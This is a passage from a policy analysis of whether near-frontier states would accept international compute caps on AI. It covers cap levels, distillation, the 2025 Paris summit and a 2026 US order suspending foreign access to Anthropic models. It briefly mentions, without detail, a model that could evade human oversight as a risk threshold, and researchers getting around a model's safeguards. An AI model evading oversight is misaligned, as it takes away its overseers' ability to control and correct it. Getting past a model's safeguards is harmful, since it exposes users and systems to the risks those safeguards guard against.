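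The draft also explains why its proposed deal would cover the followers. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Based on the ranking above, that country could well be France, South Korea or the UAE. The draft's offer to the followers includes security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This offer would add to *a*, the second section's term for the access a deal guarantees. States that refused could face sanctions and would lose access to AI chips.

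### What each level would stop

The table uses Grok 4 to represent today's frontier because it has the largest known training run, although the leaders have probably exceeded it since. South Korea's planned run is the 120-day one calculated above. Japan's Noetra plans to have 27,500 Rubin chips, which would supply about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 120 days.

| Cap (FLOP) | Effect on the leaders | Effect on the six |
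|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | could repeat Grok 4 but not exceed it | could carry out South Korea's and Japan's planned runs |
| 10²⁶ | could not repeat Grok 4 | South Korea would have to stop after 83 days, Japan after 30 |
| 10²⁵ | limited to a fiftieth of Grok 4 | France could barely repeat Large 4; the others could still grow |
| 10²⁴ | limited to a five-hundredth of Grok 4 | only India and Saudi Arabia could repeat their models above |

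A common cap at today's frontier would leave the followers a lot of room to grow and, as in Japan's case, fix the level they are trying to reach. If frontier compute continued to grow fivefold each year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, it would exceed 10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2027, and South Korea's training run would be about 1 per cent of that. Under a cap at Grok 4's level, the same run would be almost 30 per cent of the largest legal run. A South Korean government that cared only about its relative position should therefore welcome such a cap.

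A low cap would apply equally to every new training run, but states would start with unequal models. The 2025 draft would allow the continued use of current AI, so American companies could keep selling models trained with hundreds of times more compute than any new model could legally use. France could keep running Large 4 but could not train a successor of the same size, possibly for decades, since the draft allows for a halt that long if the safety problems prove hard enough. French developers would therefore have reason to object. A cap of 10²⁵ would suit them better, since it would limit the leaders' new models to about the size of Mistral's.

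A freeze would turn the existing gaps into legal limits. American developers could train with up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. French developers would be limited to at most 1/30 of that, Emirati developers to about 1/100 if K2-V2 or K2 Horizon is their largest run, and Indian developers to less than 1/600. South Korea's limit would depend on timing. It would be 1/250 of the American limit if the freeze came into force now and A.X K1 set the level, but almost 1/3 if the freeze came into force after the frontier project's first full run. A government that expected a freeze might therefore rush its largest training run and stall negotiations until the run was finished, even if it did not oppose limits in principle.

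### How long a compute cap would hold

All of this assumes that compute is a good measure of what a model can do, but it is becoming a worse one. The 2025 draft cites evidence that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, too little to require approval or monitoring. In less than six years, a developer could match Grok 4 without exceeding the cap. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the draft, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of seven on its own.

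For this reason the draft would restrict research into better AI methods as well as large training runs. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and proposes monitoring them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that permitted runs used only approved methods. These restrictions could hurt followers more than leaders, because a developer with few chips has to compete through better methods. Motif, for example, would need to show that the architecture it designed was on the approved list.

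Comparing parameter counts can exaggerate how quickly models' compute needs are falling. Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, notes that Qwen 3.8 27B, a small Chinese open model, scored 52 in August, one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. But GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion of them at a time. If the small model uses all 27 billion of its parameters, it needs about a third less compute per token, not 28 times less as the total counts suggest. The result is still discouraging for the six, because a free model that fits on a single powerful chip scored five points higher than the best South Korean model.

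Distillation also weakens the measure, because the compute used to train the stronger model does not count towards the model that imitates it. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 worked answers, most of them written by its R1 model, and the smaller models gained much of R1's skill in mathematics. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter model took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training R1 itself took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much. Even several passes would stay below the 2025 draft's monitoring threshold, and far below its limit for modifying existing open-weight models.

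Copying would favour the followers under any cap that left the leaders' existing models in use, because French or Indian developers could keep learning from stronger models while the leaders could no longer extend their lead by training larger ones. American companies could try to prevent this by restricting access to their closed models, but they could not withdraw weights already released. Copying alone cannot make a follower's model better than the one it copies, so it would make a cap easier to accept for a government that wants models nearly as good as the leaders', but much less so for one that wants to overtake them.

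## The Paris summit of 2025: from safety to investment

No government has yet had to accept or refuse any of these caps. Governments have come closest to discussing them together at a series of AI summits that Britain started in November 2023. France hosted the third, in Paris in February 2025, and shifted its focus from the dangers of frontier AI to investment. France had changed course before most of the events that could explain the change, and the loudest opponent of regulation in Paris was the United States. The summit is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a state just behind the leaders got in the way of limits.

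### What Bletchley and Seoul left for Paris

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park and invited about 100 people from some 30 countries. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China and all six states studied here. The declaration warned that people might misuse the most capable models, for example in cyberattacks or biotechnology, and that humans might fail to keep control of them. The governments also backed a scientific report on AI risks led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with the leading AI companies that governments should help test new models.

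South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries, again including all six, promised to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. Their examples included a model that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The 16 companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including G42 and Mistral, were to publish their own thresholds by then.

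These thresholds concerned what a model can do, not the compute used to train it. The ministers did not specify what would happen when a model crossed one. Governments could have required reporting, required added safeguards or banned the model outright. But a cap on capabilities needs an agreed threshold, and more than two dozen governments had now promised to look for one.

South Korea had also begun to move the series away from safety. It dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name and made innovation and inclusion core themes (Pouget 2024, *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*).

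### What happened in Paris

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* lists five themes, none of them specifically about the dangers of frontier models: AI in the public interest; its effect on jobs; culture and innovation; trust; and international governance.

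Bengio's team had presented an interim version of the Safety Report in Seoul and published the first full edition shortly before the Paris summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the report was discussed in a back room at the summit. Groups that wanted to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks hastily booked hotels around the city. He adds that the opening address dismissed existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it, as science fiction.

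Many of the companies that had made promises in Seoul kept them. G42 and South Korea's Naver published their frameworks in time, but Mistral did not. CSIS reports that none of the companies presented a framework at the official event, where they showed new products instead.

Investment got more attention than risk at the summit. Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France and compared it to Stargate, the $500 billion American project announced three weeks earlier. He also promoted France's nuclear electricity by adapting President Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill," saying "here we just 'plug baby, plug!'"

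Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion plan for the whole Union. Three-quarters of it was a pledge by a private initiative of more than 60 European companies and investors, although Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the whole plan an investment fund. The Commission's own programme, InvestAI, was to add the other €50 billion.

### The statement and its signatories

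The summit's final text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), commends the two earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but it does not mention the thresholds that ministers had promised to identify. It calls for AI to be safe and trustworthy, as well as open, inclusive and sustainable, but its one specific promise about risk is to keep addressing the threat to "information integrity", meaning mainly false or manipulated content. It also calls for governments to avoid "market concentration", a long-standing French concern.

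The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, France, India, the UAE, South Korea and Japan signed. Six countries that had signed at Bletchley are missing: Saudi Arabia, the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines and Turkey. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several countries besides the United States and Britain refused, but Saudi Arabia does not seem to have given a public reason. It might have objected, or it might not have sent anyone with authority to sign.

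Britain and the United States objected to the statement for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He warned that hasty laws could kill the technology, attacked Europe's rules on online content and data protection, and said the United States intended to keep its lead in AI.

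India co-chaired the summit with France, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi took over as host for the next one. Two officials, Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry, led the working group on governance. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes seven months of meetings between 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The aim was to map the whole field of AI governance, from technical standards to ethics, with safety frameworks as one item among many. India therefore shares responsibility for the broad agenda, although France chose it first.

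### What became of the €109 billion

Most of the €109 billion was for data centres, and between €30 and €50 billion of it was to come from the UAE, according to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025). Another €20 billion was from Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm. Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance* reports that up to €15 billion of Brookfield's money was for data centres built by its subsidiary Data4. Together, the UAE and Brookfield account for between about half and two-thirds of the total.

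The French government does not appear to have published a running total in euros, so progress has to be measured in sites and megawatts. In January 2026 the ministry for AI counted 13 investors that had announced projects at the summit or at France's investment conferences. More than three-quarters of them had secured a site or were securing one, according to the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026).

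The parliamentary inquiry at which Mensch testified obtained less favourable figures from RTE, which operates the high-voltage grid. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026) gives these figures for every data centre large enough to connect directly to that grid, including those not announced at the summit.

| Stage | Power (GW) | What it means |
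|---|---|---|
| Capacity reserved | 14.9 | the developer has started paying for studies but may drop the project |
| Connection agreement signed | 1.2 | the developer usually has its permits and has paid about 30% of the connection cost |
| In service | 0.6 | eight sites |

The ministry gave a much higher figure of 5.8 gigawatts for projects with a site and a commitment on grid connection. It probably counted weaker commitments than the signed agreements in the table.

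How much power €109 billion would buy depends on whether it covers the chips. At Mensch's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, which includes them, it would pay for about 2.5 gigawatts. SoftBank later promised France 3.1 gigawatts for about €45 billion, a price so low that it probably excludes most of the chips. At that rate, €109 billion would pay for 7.5 gigawatts. The 1.2 gigawatts with signed agreements would therefore be between a sixth and a half of what Macron announced, even if all those projects had been part of his total.

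Hardly anything announced at the summit could have been running by mid-2026. The eight sites in service took an average of four to five years to get connected, so they were decided on long before February 2025. The summit and its publicity may still have had an effect. Developers reserved 7.7 gigawatts in 2025, more than five times as much as in 2024, and another 3.1 gigawatts in early 2026. RTE expects many of these developers to give up. About 30 per cent of the large projects due to connect by 2030 go ahead in one of its scenarios, and about 60 per cent in the other.

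The flagship project, Campus IA at Fouju, shows how far a large pledge can be from a working data centre. It would draw up to 1.4 gigawatts, more than all the signed agreements combined, so they cannot cover it at full size. Six legal challenges from environmental groups were pending in late November 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026). The UAE's fund MGX controls the project company, and Bpifrance, Nvidia and Mistral hold minority stakes. The company plans to sell the land to data-centre developers, and the UAE's Khazna is the favourite to build the first part. The developer DataOne's most advanced project, near Grenoble, has G42's subsidiary Core42 as its client. Core42 will own the chips and decide who uses them.

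French companies hold 44 per cent of the reserved capacity and American companies 28 per cent. Many of the French companies are property developers and energy firms that intend to sell to the highest bidder, so these shares are a poor guide to who will use the capacity. Chatelain expects the large American cloud companies to win most of it, since they can sign contracts worth tens of billions.

In June 2026 companies pledged another €93 billion at the annual Choose France investment conference, up to €75 billion of it from SoftBank. Nachez, in *Choose France 2026*, classes only SoftBank's first €45 billion as firm. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch built on other people's billions*, points out that Macron does not control the money his case depends on. The same was true of the €109 billion, which was never state spending, so France can't deliver it by passing a budget,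 as South Korea did with its frontier project.

### When France changed course

France may have shifted the summit's focus from safety to investment to protect its industry, to please the new American administration, or to respond to DeepSeek's cheap model. Or its officials may have believed that the earlier summits had the wrong priorities. The dates rule out the new administration and DeepSeek's model as the original cause.

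| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit; France opposes binding duties on foundation models in the EU's AI Act |
| March 2024 | France's AI commission publishes its report |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit; British officials already call the next one the "AI Action Summit" |
| July 2024 | Pouget writes that France has "deprioritized" frontier risks; the governance working group starts at about this time |
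| November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the US election |
| 20–21 January 2025 | Trump takes office; DeepSeek releases R1; the Stargate project is announced |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit |

France had chosen the summit's name and priorities at least five months before Trump won, while Joe Biden was still in office and committed to the work on thresholds. Trump's victory more likely explains why France met so little resistance. A Biden or Harris administration would probably have pressed for the proposals that ministers had promised in Seoul. Without American support, Britain was the main government left to complain, and within days of the summit it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

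The statement's text also fits this reading. The Times, cited by Ó hÉigeartaigh, reported that the Americans wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's effect on the environment or the United Nations. The final version leaves out existential risk but refers repeatedly to the other two. If France had been writing to please Washington, it would have dropped all three, but it left out only the one that its own officials already considered exaggerated.

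DeepSeek released R1 three weeks before the summit, far too late to have shaped the agenda. It may have changed the mood, since DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 is based on, at under $6 million. To a French minister, this suggested that a follower could catch up without spending as much as the Americans. It raised *p*, the chance of reaching the frontier as defined in the second section, and would have given France more reason to resist a cap if anyone had proposed one.

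Rivalry with Stargate better explains the €109 billion for data centres, because Macron himself compared the two. A cheap Chinese model is a poor reason to spend that much. But investors do not plan gigawatt sites in the three weeks between Stargate's announcement and the summit, so the rivalry probably affected how France presented the money more than whether investors committed it.

### Industry or conviction

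French industrial interest and a sincere disagreement about priorities were both present before mid-2024, and they are hard to separate because the same people often expressed both. Anne Bouverot, whom Macron put in charge of the summit, had co-chaired the AI commission that reported in March 2024, and Mensch and Cédric O were members. Pouget says the commission's report largely dismissed the dangers of frontier models as hype and suggested that others were using them to justify barriers that would favour the companies already in the lead.

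The French commission's example was an order Biden signed in October 2023, which sought, among other things, to make American cloud companies report to Washington when foreigners used their machines to train powerful models. The commission described this requirement as a way to slow foreign AI development, help economic espionage and strengthen American domination. The order also imposed reporting duties on American developers, but this does not seem to have changed the commission's view.

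This is much closer to the lock-in argument than anything France said about the AI Act, because an official French body was arguing that safety rules could fix the existing order in place. The rule was only a duty to report, which followers should accept with little resistance if the lock-in argument is right. France probably objected because the reports would go to a rival's government. Its objection would therefore be weaker against a rule that an international body enforced, especially one in which France had a seat.

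There is also decent evidence of sincerity. Macron has promoted open AI since at least 2018, five years before Mistral existed. The commission wanted governments to worry about the concentration of power over AI, disruption to work, and the loss of languages and cultures. Many people with no stake in French industry share those concerns. At the Paris summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" and warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

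A better test is how France acted when its principles conflicted with its interest in investment. The Paris statement called for less market concentration. Yet at Campus IA, only Mistral's share and a partnership with the École polytechnique are firmly reserved for European users. Chatelain found that Bpifrance explained its decision to go into business with MGX by citing the fund's excellent access to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A government whose first concern was concentration would have insisted on reserving more of the site for European users before supporting it.

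Industrial interest is therefore the better-supported explanation, provided it includes France's wish to attract data centres as well as to protect Mistral. The stated principles may still have been sincere. French officials could believe that the dangers were exaggerated, and probably found this easier to believe because it suited French companies.

### The case for Paris

Supporters of the Paris summit can point out that Bletchley's guests were mostly from countries that already had advanced AI. Governments with little computing power often worry most about missing out on AI altogether. Before the summit, Pouget thought this gave France an appealing message, as long as it could convince others that it was doing more than protecting its own companies. Twice as many countries signed the Paris text as had signed Bletchley's, and China signed both.

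The summit also produced some projects on harms that are already visible. Governments and foundations launched Current AI, a partnership with an initial $400 million to pay for public-interest datasets and tools. France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the UN's telecoms agency started a coalition on AI's environmental effects. The signatories promised a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs.

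Critics replied that this was very little for such a large event. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is more damaging to the defence, because he found that even discussion of present harms was muted. Those harms should have dominated the programme if France had simply preferred to focus on them over future ones. Current AI's $400 million was less than half a per cent of the investment Macron announced in the same week.

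Ó hÉigeartaigh concedes part of the case for a broader summit. He argues that governments should not try to force safety back into the series, because a meeting that also covers inclusion, growth and jobs will produce weak results on all of them. He would prefer separate talks on the most advanced models, with security experts and the countries that build them. This is a reasonable division of labour, since 100 countries were never likely to agree on when a model becomes dangerous. But France took over the only regular meeting of heads of government on frontier risk and did not replace it, which left no forum for the promised proposals on thresholds.

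### How much one host's agenda can show

A host controls its agenda more than almost anything else in diplomacy, so France's choice of agenda is good evidence of what it wanted. France could have asked ministers for their proposals on thresholds and still held the investment conference. It did not ask, which shows that it put little value on the work on thresholds. This does not show that France would have refused a limit, because nobody in Paris proposed one. France would have run the summit in much the same way whether it feared being locked into third place or thought the whole subject of limits was a distraction.

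The other near-frontier states make the summit even weaker evidence. South Korea also wanted to be among the leaders, yet it co-hosted the meeting that produced the promise on thresholds. Britain's influence and American support help explain this, and South Korea gave up nothing at the time by making the promise. But if being just behind the frontier were enough to turn a host against limits, the Seoul summit should have been more like the Paris one. Japan, India, the UAE, South Korea and France all signed both texts, so we can infer little from their signatures in February 2025 beyond a willingness to sign what the host proposes.

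The United States is harder to reconcile with the lock-in argument, which implies that a leader will object to limits less than its followers do. American companies were ahead at all three summits, but the government signed in 2023 and 2024 and refused in 2025. The election had changed its position, while its rank stayed the same. Vance attacked regulation in general, and above all European rules that cost American companies money, so his speech is not a direct answer to the question of a cap. The leading countries were also divided, since China signed the statement and Chinese experts came to Paris to call for cooperation on AI risks. Still, France had only left frontier risk off the main programme, while the United States, which had the most to gain from freezing the current ranking, sent its vice president to argue against holding AI back.

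## How the risk of losing American models and chips changes the choice

In June 2026, sixteen months after Vance argued in Paris against holding AI back, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of the strongest American models. The order did not limit what American companies could build.

Under a common cap, American and French developers would have to stop at the same level of compute, but the June order left Anthropic free to train a stronger model the next day and Mistral free to train whatever it could afford. Foreigners lost access to existing models, and their governments had no part in the decision. With a treaty, a state can negotiate the terms before joining. An order like this therefore gives followers a new reason to build their own models and leaves them free to do so.

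Foreign governments already knew about American chip controls, which cause harm gradually, but they can lose access in an afternoon to a model that runs on Anthropic's machines.

### From Mythos Preview to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it rated better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and instead let selected organisations use it to repair their own systems through Project Glasswing. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) puts the membership at about 200 organisations in about 15 countries. Other governments wanted to join because attackers might soon have similar tools.

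Japan's finance ministry negotiated with the US Treasury for access to Claude Mythos, a commercial model from Anthropic. On 22 May the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told her of plans to give Japan access. The Nation's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026) reported that this was expected within two weeks. Katayama confirmed on 2 June that the Japanese government and some financial institutions had access, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). She thanked the American side for keeping its commitment and described Anthropic as a private company "at least in principle".

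The Korean members joined in the same expansion. They included Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the state's internet security agency, according to *US export controls on Mythos* (Shin, 2026).

Also on 2 June, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government access to new models 30 days before release.

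A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

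The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls for a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's later tests, which found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. On that evidence, the order did little to deny foreign users this ability, although it cut off access to everything else the two models could do.

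The order's legal basis was also new. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also told companies, in three published opinions, that using software remotely was not an export. An American customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. If the department's interpretation holds up in court, the US government could cut foreigners off from any American model without a new law.

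On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He credited Anthropic with working to address the risks (Fortune, 2026). The same day, OpenAI released its next models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6 and confirms that Washington had asked for the limit. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

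Not all foreign users regained access. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first and was still working with the government on access for Glasswing's foreign members. That may be why *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Financial Express, 2026) reported in July that Washington had kept its restrictions on Mythos 5 for India, although Anthropic had announced the end of the controls on both models.

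Anthropic also promised to give the US government expanded early access to its strongest new models and their safeguards. The arrangement lets the government see a frontier model before anyone abroad does and influence who gets it next, but it doesn't limit how strong the model may be.

### What officials in the six states did

The order came just before President Macron hosted the G7 summit at Evian. Newsday (2026) reports that he called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". He asked Washington to share its best models and promised more money for French AI in case it refused. Leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which The National (2026) describes as countries or companies that would get broader access, partly to strengthen their defences against China.

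In the G7 Research Group's *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), Macron also called for international regulation of frontier models to keep them from authoritarian regimes and from people who could threaten cybersecurity. Democracies would set common standards, and ministers were to finalise the plan in September. Like the American order, his proposal includes some states and excludes others, and he mainly wanted France to be included.

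Answering a deputy, the economy minister, Roland Lescure, repeated two announcements that the prime minister had made that morning (Assemblée nationale, *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, 2026). The government would invest still more in sovereign AI, and the domestic intelligence service would replace the American company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, and Jordan Bardella of the far right called for AI sovereignty.

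*Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, calls the order a "kill switch" and urges Europe to build its own frontier research, using part of the public supercomputers. More important for caps, it treats talk of catastrophic risk as a strategy by which large companies keep the best technology to themselves. The council saw the order as confirming the 2024 suspicion of France's AI commission that safety serves as a pretext for exclusion.

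Japan's finance minister, Katayama, reacted differently. On 16 June she said that Japan had received no precise official explanation, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. The interruption did not trouble her much, since Japan was still setting up its tests. She was more concerned that three days of worldwide release might have increased the risk of attacks. She added that if Washington had some say over what information came out, being treated "on a most-favored basis" would be enough for Japan.

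A month later, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2026) set out a longer-term answer. The government promises to avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" and wants to make Japanese chips, equipment and materials harder for the rest of the world to do without. But it plans to inspect critical government systems with the strongest models available, which for now means American ones. It also wants its AI safety institute to evaluate such models, and wants Japan to lead international talks on governing them.

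South Korea's members of Glasswing had received login details but had not begun using Mythos in earnest when they lost access. A science ministry official told Shin that the government was calmly establishing the facts, and the National Security Office led discussions on how to respond. Ha Jung-woo, until recently the president's AI secretary, wrote that such things could happen at any time and that countries needed their own capabilities. Anthropic and the Korean government were still dealing with each other on 18 June, when Anthropic added details of a memorandum between them to the announcement of its Seoul office. Five weeks after the order, the science minister proposed the frontier project that parliament has since funded.

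India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said that as a fallback his ministry could test critical code with other models that he estimated were 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes calls from outside government to adopt Chinese models and to create a fund of 500 billion rupees a year. The fund, which was not official policy, would be about 24 times the IndiaAI Mission's average yearly budget.

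The two Gulf states' actions are a better guide than their statements. Leber and colleagues recall that Gulf officials had expected the Trump administration to supply chips good enough for their companies to train frontier models. The UAE obtained its exemption from chip licences within weeks of the June order. Both states also keep other suppliers as options, and *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that the UAE has invested in Mistral.

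### Imports with a weaker model in reserve

Leicht and Ball's advice to compete at adapting frontier AI rather than building it depends on a reliable supply. In an essay, Leicht distinguishes three dangers for importers: a supplier may raise its prices, ration its computing power when demand is high, or, as a remote possibility, cut a country off completely.

He wants governments to sign framework agreements with the main developers that trade computing sites for access, and he proposes a remedy for each danger. For the first danger, governments would use several suppliers and keep the software that connects them under national control. For the second, they would use data centres in several countries and, if they accepted the cost, build enough capacity at home to run imported models. For the third, they would keep secure domestic computers for defence and other sensitive work, along with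 a weaker model from a dependable ally. Mistral could serve as a shared backup for Europe.

This is by far the cheapest of the proposals, and it resembles what Krishnan described. The June order exposed a weakness, since a contract with Anthropic would not have helped anyone on 12 June, when the company had to obey its own government. Buying from both Anthropic and OpenAI gives some protection against a dispute with one company, but none against a rule covering both. The reserve model also causes problems while foreign models are still available. Leicht warns that governments tend to push their own firms and offices into using a national model even when a foreign one is better, and that a subsidised laboratory can keep reporting good progress for years while falling further behind the frontier.

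### A frontier model for $500 billion

Days after the order, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model themselves. He leaves readers to decide whether his analysis is a plan or a demonstration that the idea is hopeless.

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
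| Keeping voters on side, for instance with cheaper electricity | 80 |
| Staff, including buying out their shares in American companies | 65 |
| Computing power until the new sites open | 25 |
| Existing companies' teams and data | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

That is 300 times the 10,000 chips that South Korea plans to buy for its frontier project. Yet the cost is affordable for the coalition Leicht thinks most likely, the European Union with Canada and Australia, which would spend roughly half a per cent of its combined GDP each year.

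The politics are harder, because the project would need American chips and Washington could refuse to sell them. Leicht's answer is for members to threaten to withhold the Dutch lithography machines and the materials that American chip companies need if the United States blocks the sales. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. But this would use up the coalition's best bargaining assets on a single venture. Leicht also doubts that Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because both rely on American protection. Without them, the coalition could not threaten to withhold memory chips.

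He argues that a cheaper version would fail. If Washington does cut off access to frontier models, a model a few months behind the public one is of little use, and if it doesn't, importing is better. This is too strict, because a bank that has lost access to Mythos would still prefer a model 65 per cent as good to none, particularly if its attackers have nothing better. His argument is stronger against a state that wants to match the United States than against one that wants to keep its hospitals running.

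Leicht would absorb Mistral's staff and data into the new organisation with little regard for the company's present structure, because he thinks Mistral's name no longer attracts the best researchers. The French government has built its AI policy around Mistral and would find that hard to accept.

Researchers at Oxford have drafted a plan for a multinational project in which middle powers would pool money, computing power and researchers. Such a project raises the members' joint chance of reaching the frontier, but each member has to share control. France's partners, for example, could block a use of the model that France considered vital. But governments that run a developer together would have some practice in agreeing on when to stop a training run, and no group of states has such practice today.

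### Bargaining with chips, and Pax Silica

A state can also use its industrial position to secure access, without building anything. After the June order, experts quoted in The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) urged South Korea to exploit its place in the chip supply chain. Japan's government calls the same idea "strategic indispensability". France has much less to bargain with. Its advisory council thinks data centres in France may help in negotiations, but they would not stop Washington from switching off an American service that runs in them.

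The United States had already launched Pax Silica in December 2025, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply of minerals, chips, energy and computing for AI. Japan and South Korea signed its declaration at the start, the UAE in January 2026 and India in February. France and Saudi Arabia had not signed by then, and France had at first opposed the group.

On 12 June, members did not get the better access they could hope for in return for their cooperation. The order applied to a Japanese bank exactly as it did to a French one, and the first users to get Mythos 5 back were American. Membership may count for more if Washington draws up a list of trusted partners. In the meantime, it makes it awkward for Japan and South Korea to threaten the supply chain they have promised to protect.

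A threat to withhold memory chips is also hard to repeat. South Korea earns much of its tax revenue from selling them, and American companies would look for other suppliers as soon as sales stopped. The threat is more believable as a reply to a long, complete cut-off than to one lasting eighteen days.

### What a promise of access is worth now

By the calculation in the second section, a state resists a cap when its chance of reaching the frontier times the value of getting there (*p* × *V*) exceeds the harm averted plus the access guaranteed (*h* + *a*). The June order affects three of these terms.

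The risk of losing access raises *V*, the value of a home model, because such a model now also insures against exclusion. But losing access can lower *p*, the chance of getting one, because followers learn a great deal by using and imitating the leaders' models, and they cannot imitate a model they cannot use. According to the French council, Fable 5 slowed itself down when someone tried to use it to train a copy. Leicht adds that Anthropic limits the use of its most advanced models for developing other frontier models.

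The effect on *a* depends on trust. Suppose reliable access is worth *A*, the chance of losing American models without a treaty is *c*, and the chance that the leaders keep a treaty's promise of access is *r*. The treaty then adds

a = A × (r + c − 1)

The numbers below are invented, with *A* set to 40 and *h* to 10. A state resists the cap if its chance of reaching the frontier is higher than the figure in the last column.

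| Situation | c | r | a | V | Resists if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 0.1 | 0.95 | 2 | 100 | 0.12 |
| After it, treaty trusted | 0.5 | 0.95 | 18 | 150 | 0.19 |
| After it, treaty distrusted | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4 | 150 | 0.09 |

Although a domestic model has become more valuable, the fear of exclusion makes a cap easier for the state to accept if it trusts the treaty. That fear makes a cap harder to accept if the order has convinced the state that the United States could revoke its promises with another letter.

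A treaty could earn that trust by letting each member keep a copy of the permitted models on its own machines. American companies would worry about theft, but nobody could withdraw the copies. A cap would also make the copies more useful. A stored model is now out of date within months, but under a cap it would stay close to the best model anyone could legally train. This is the best reason for a follower to prefer a rule that binds the United States over one that binds only foreigners.

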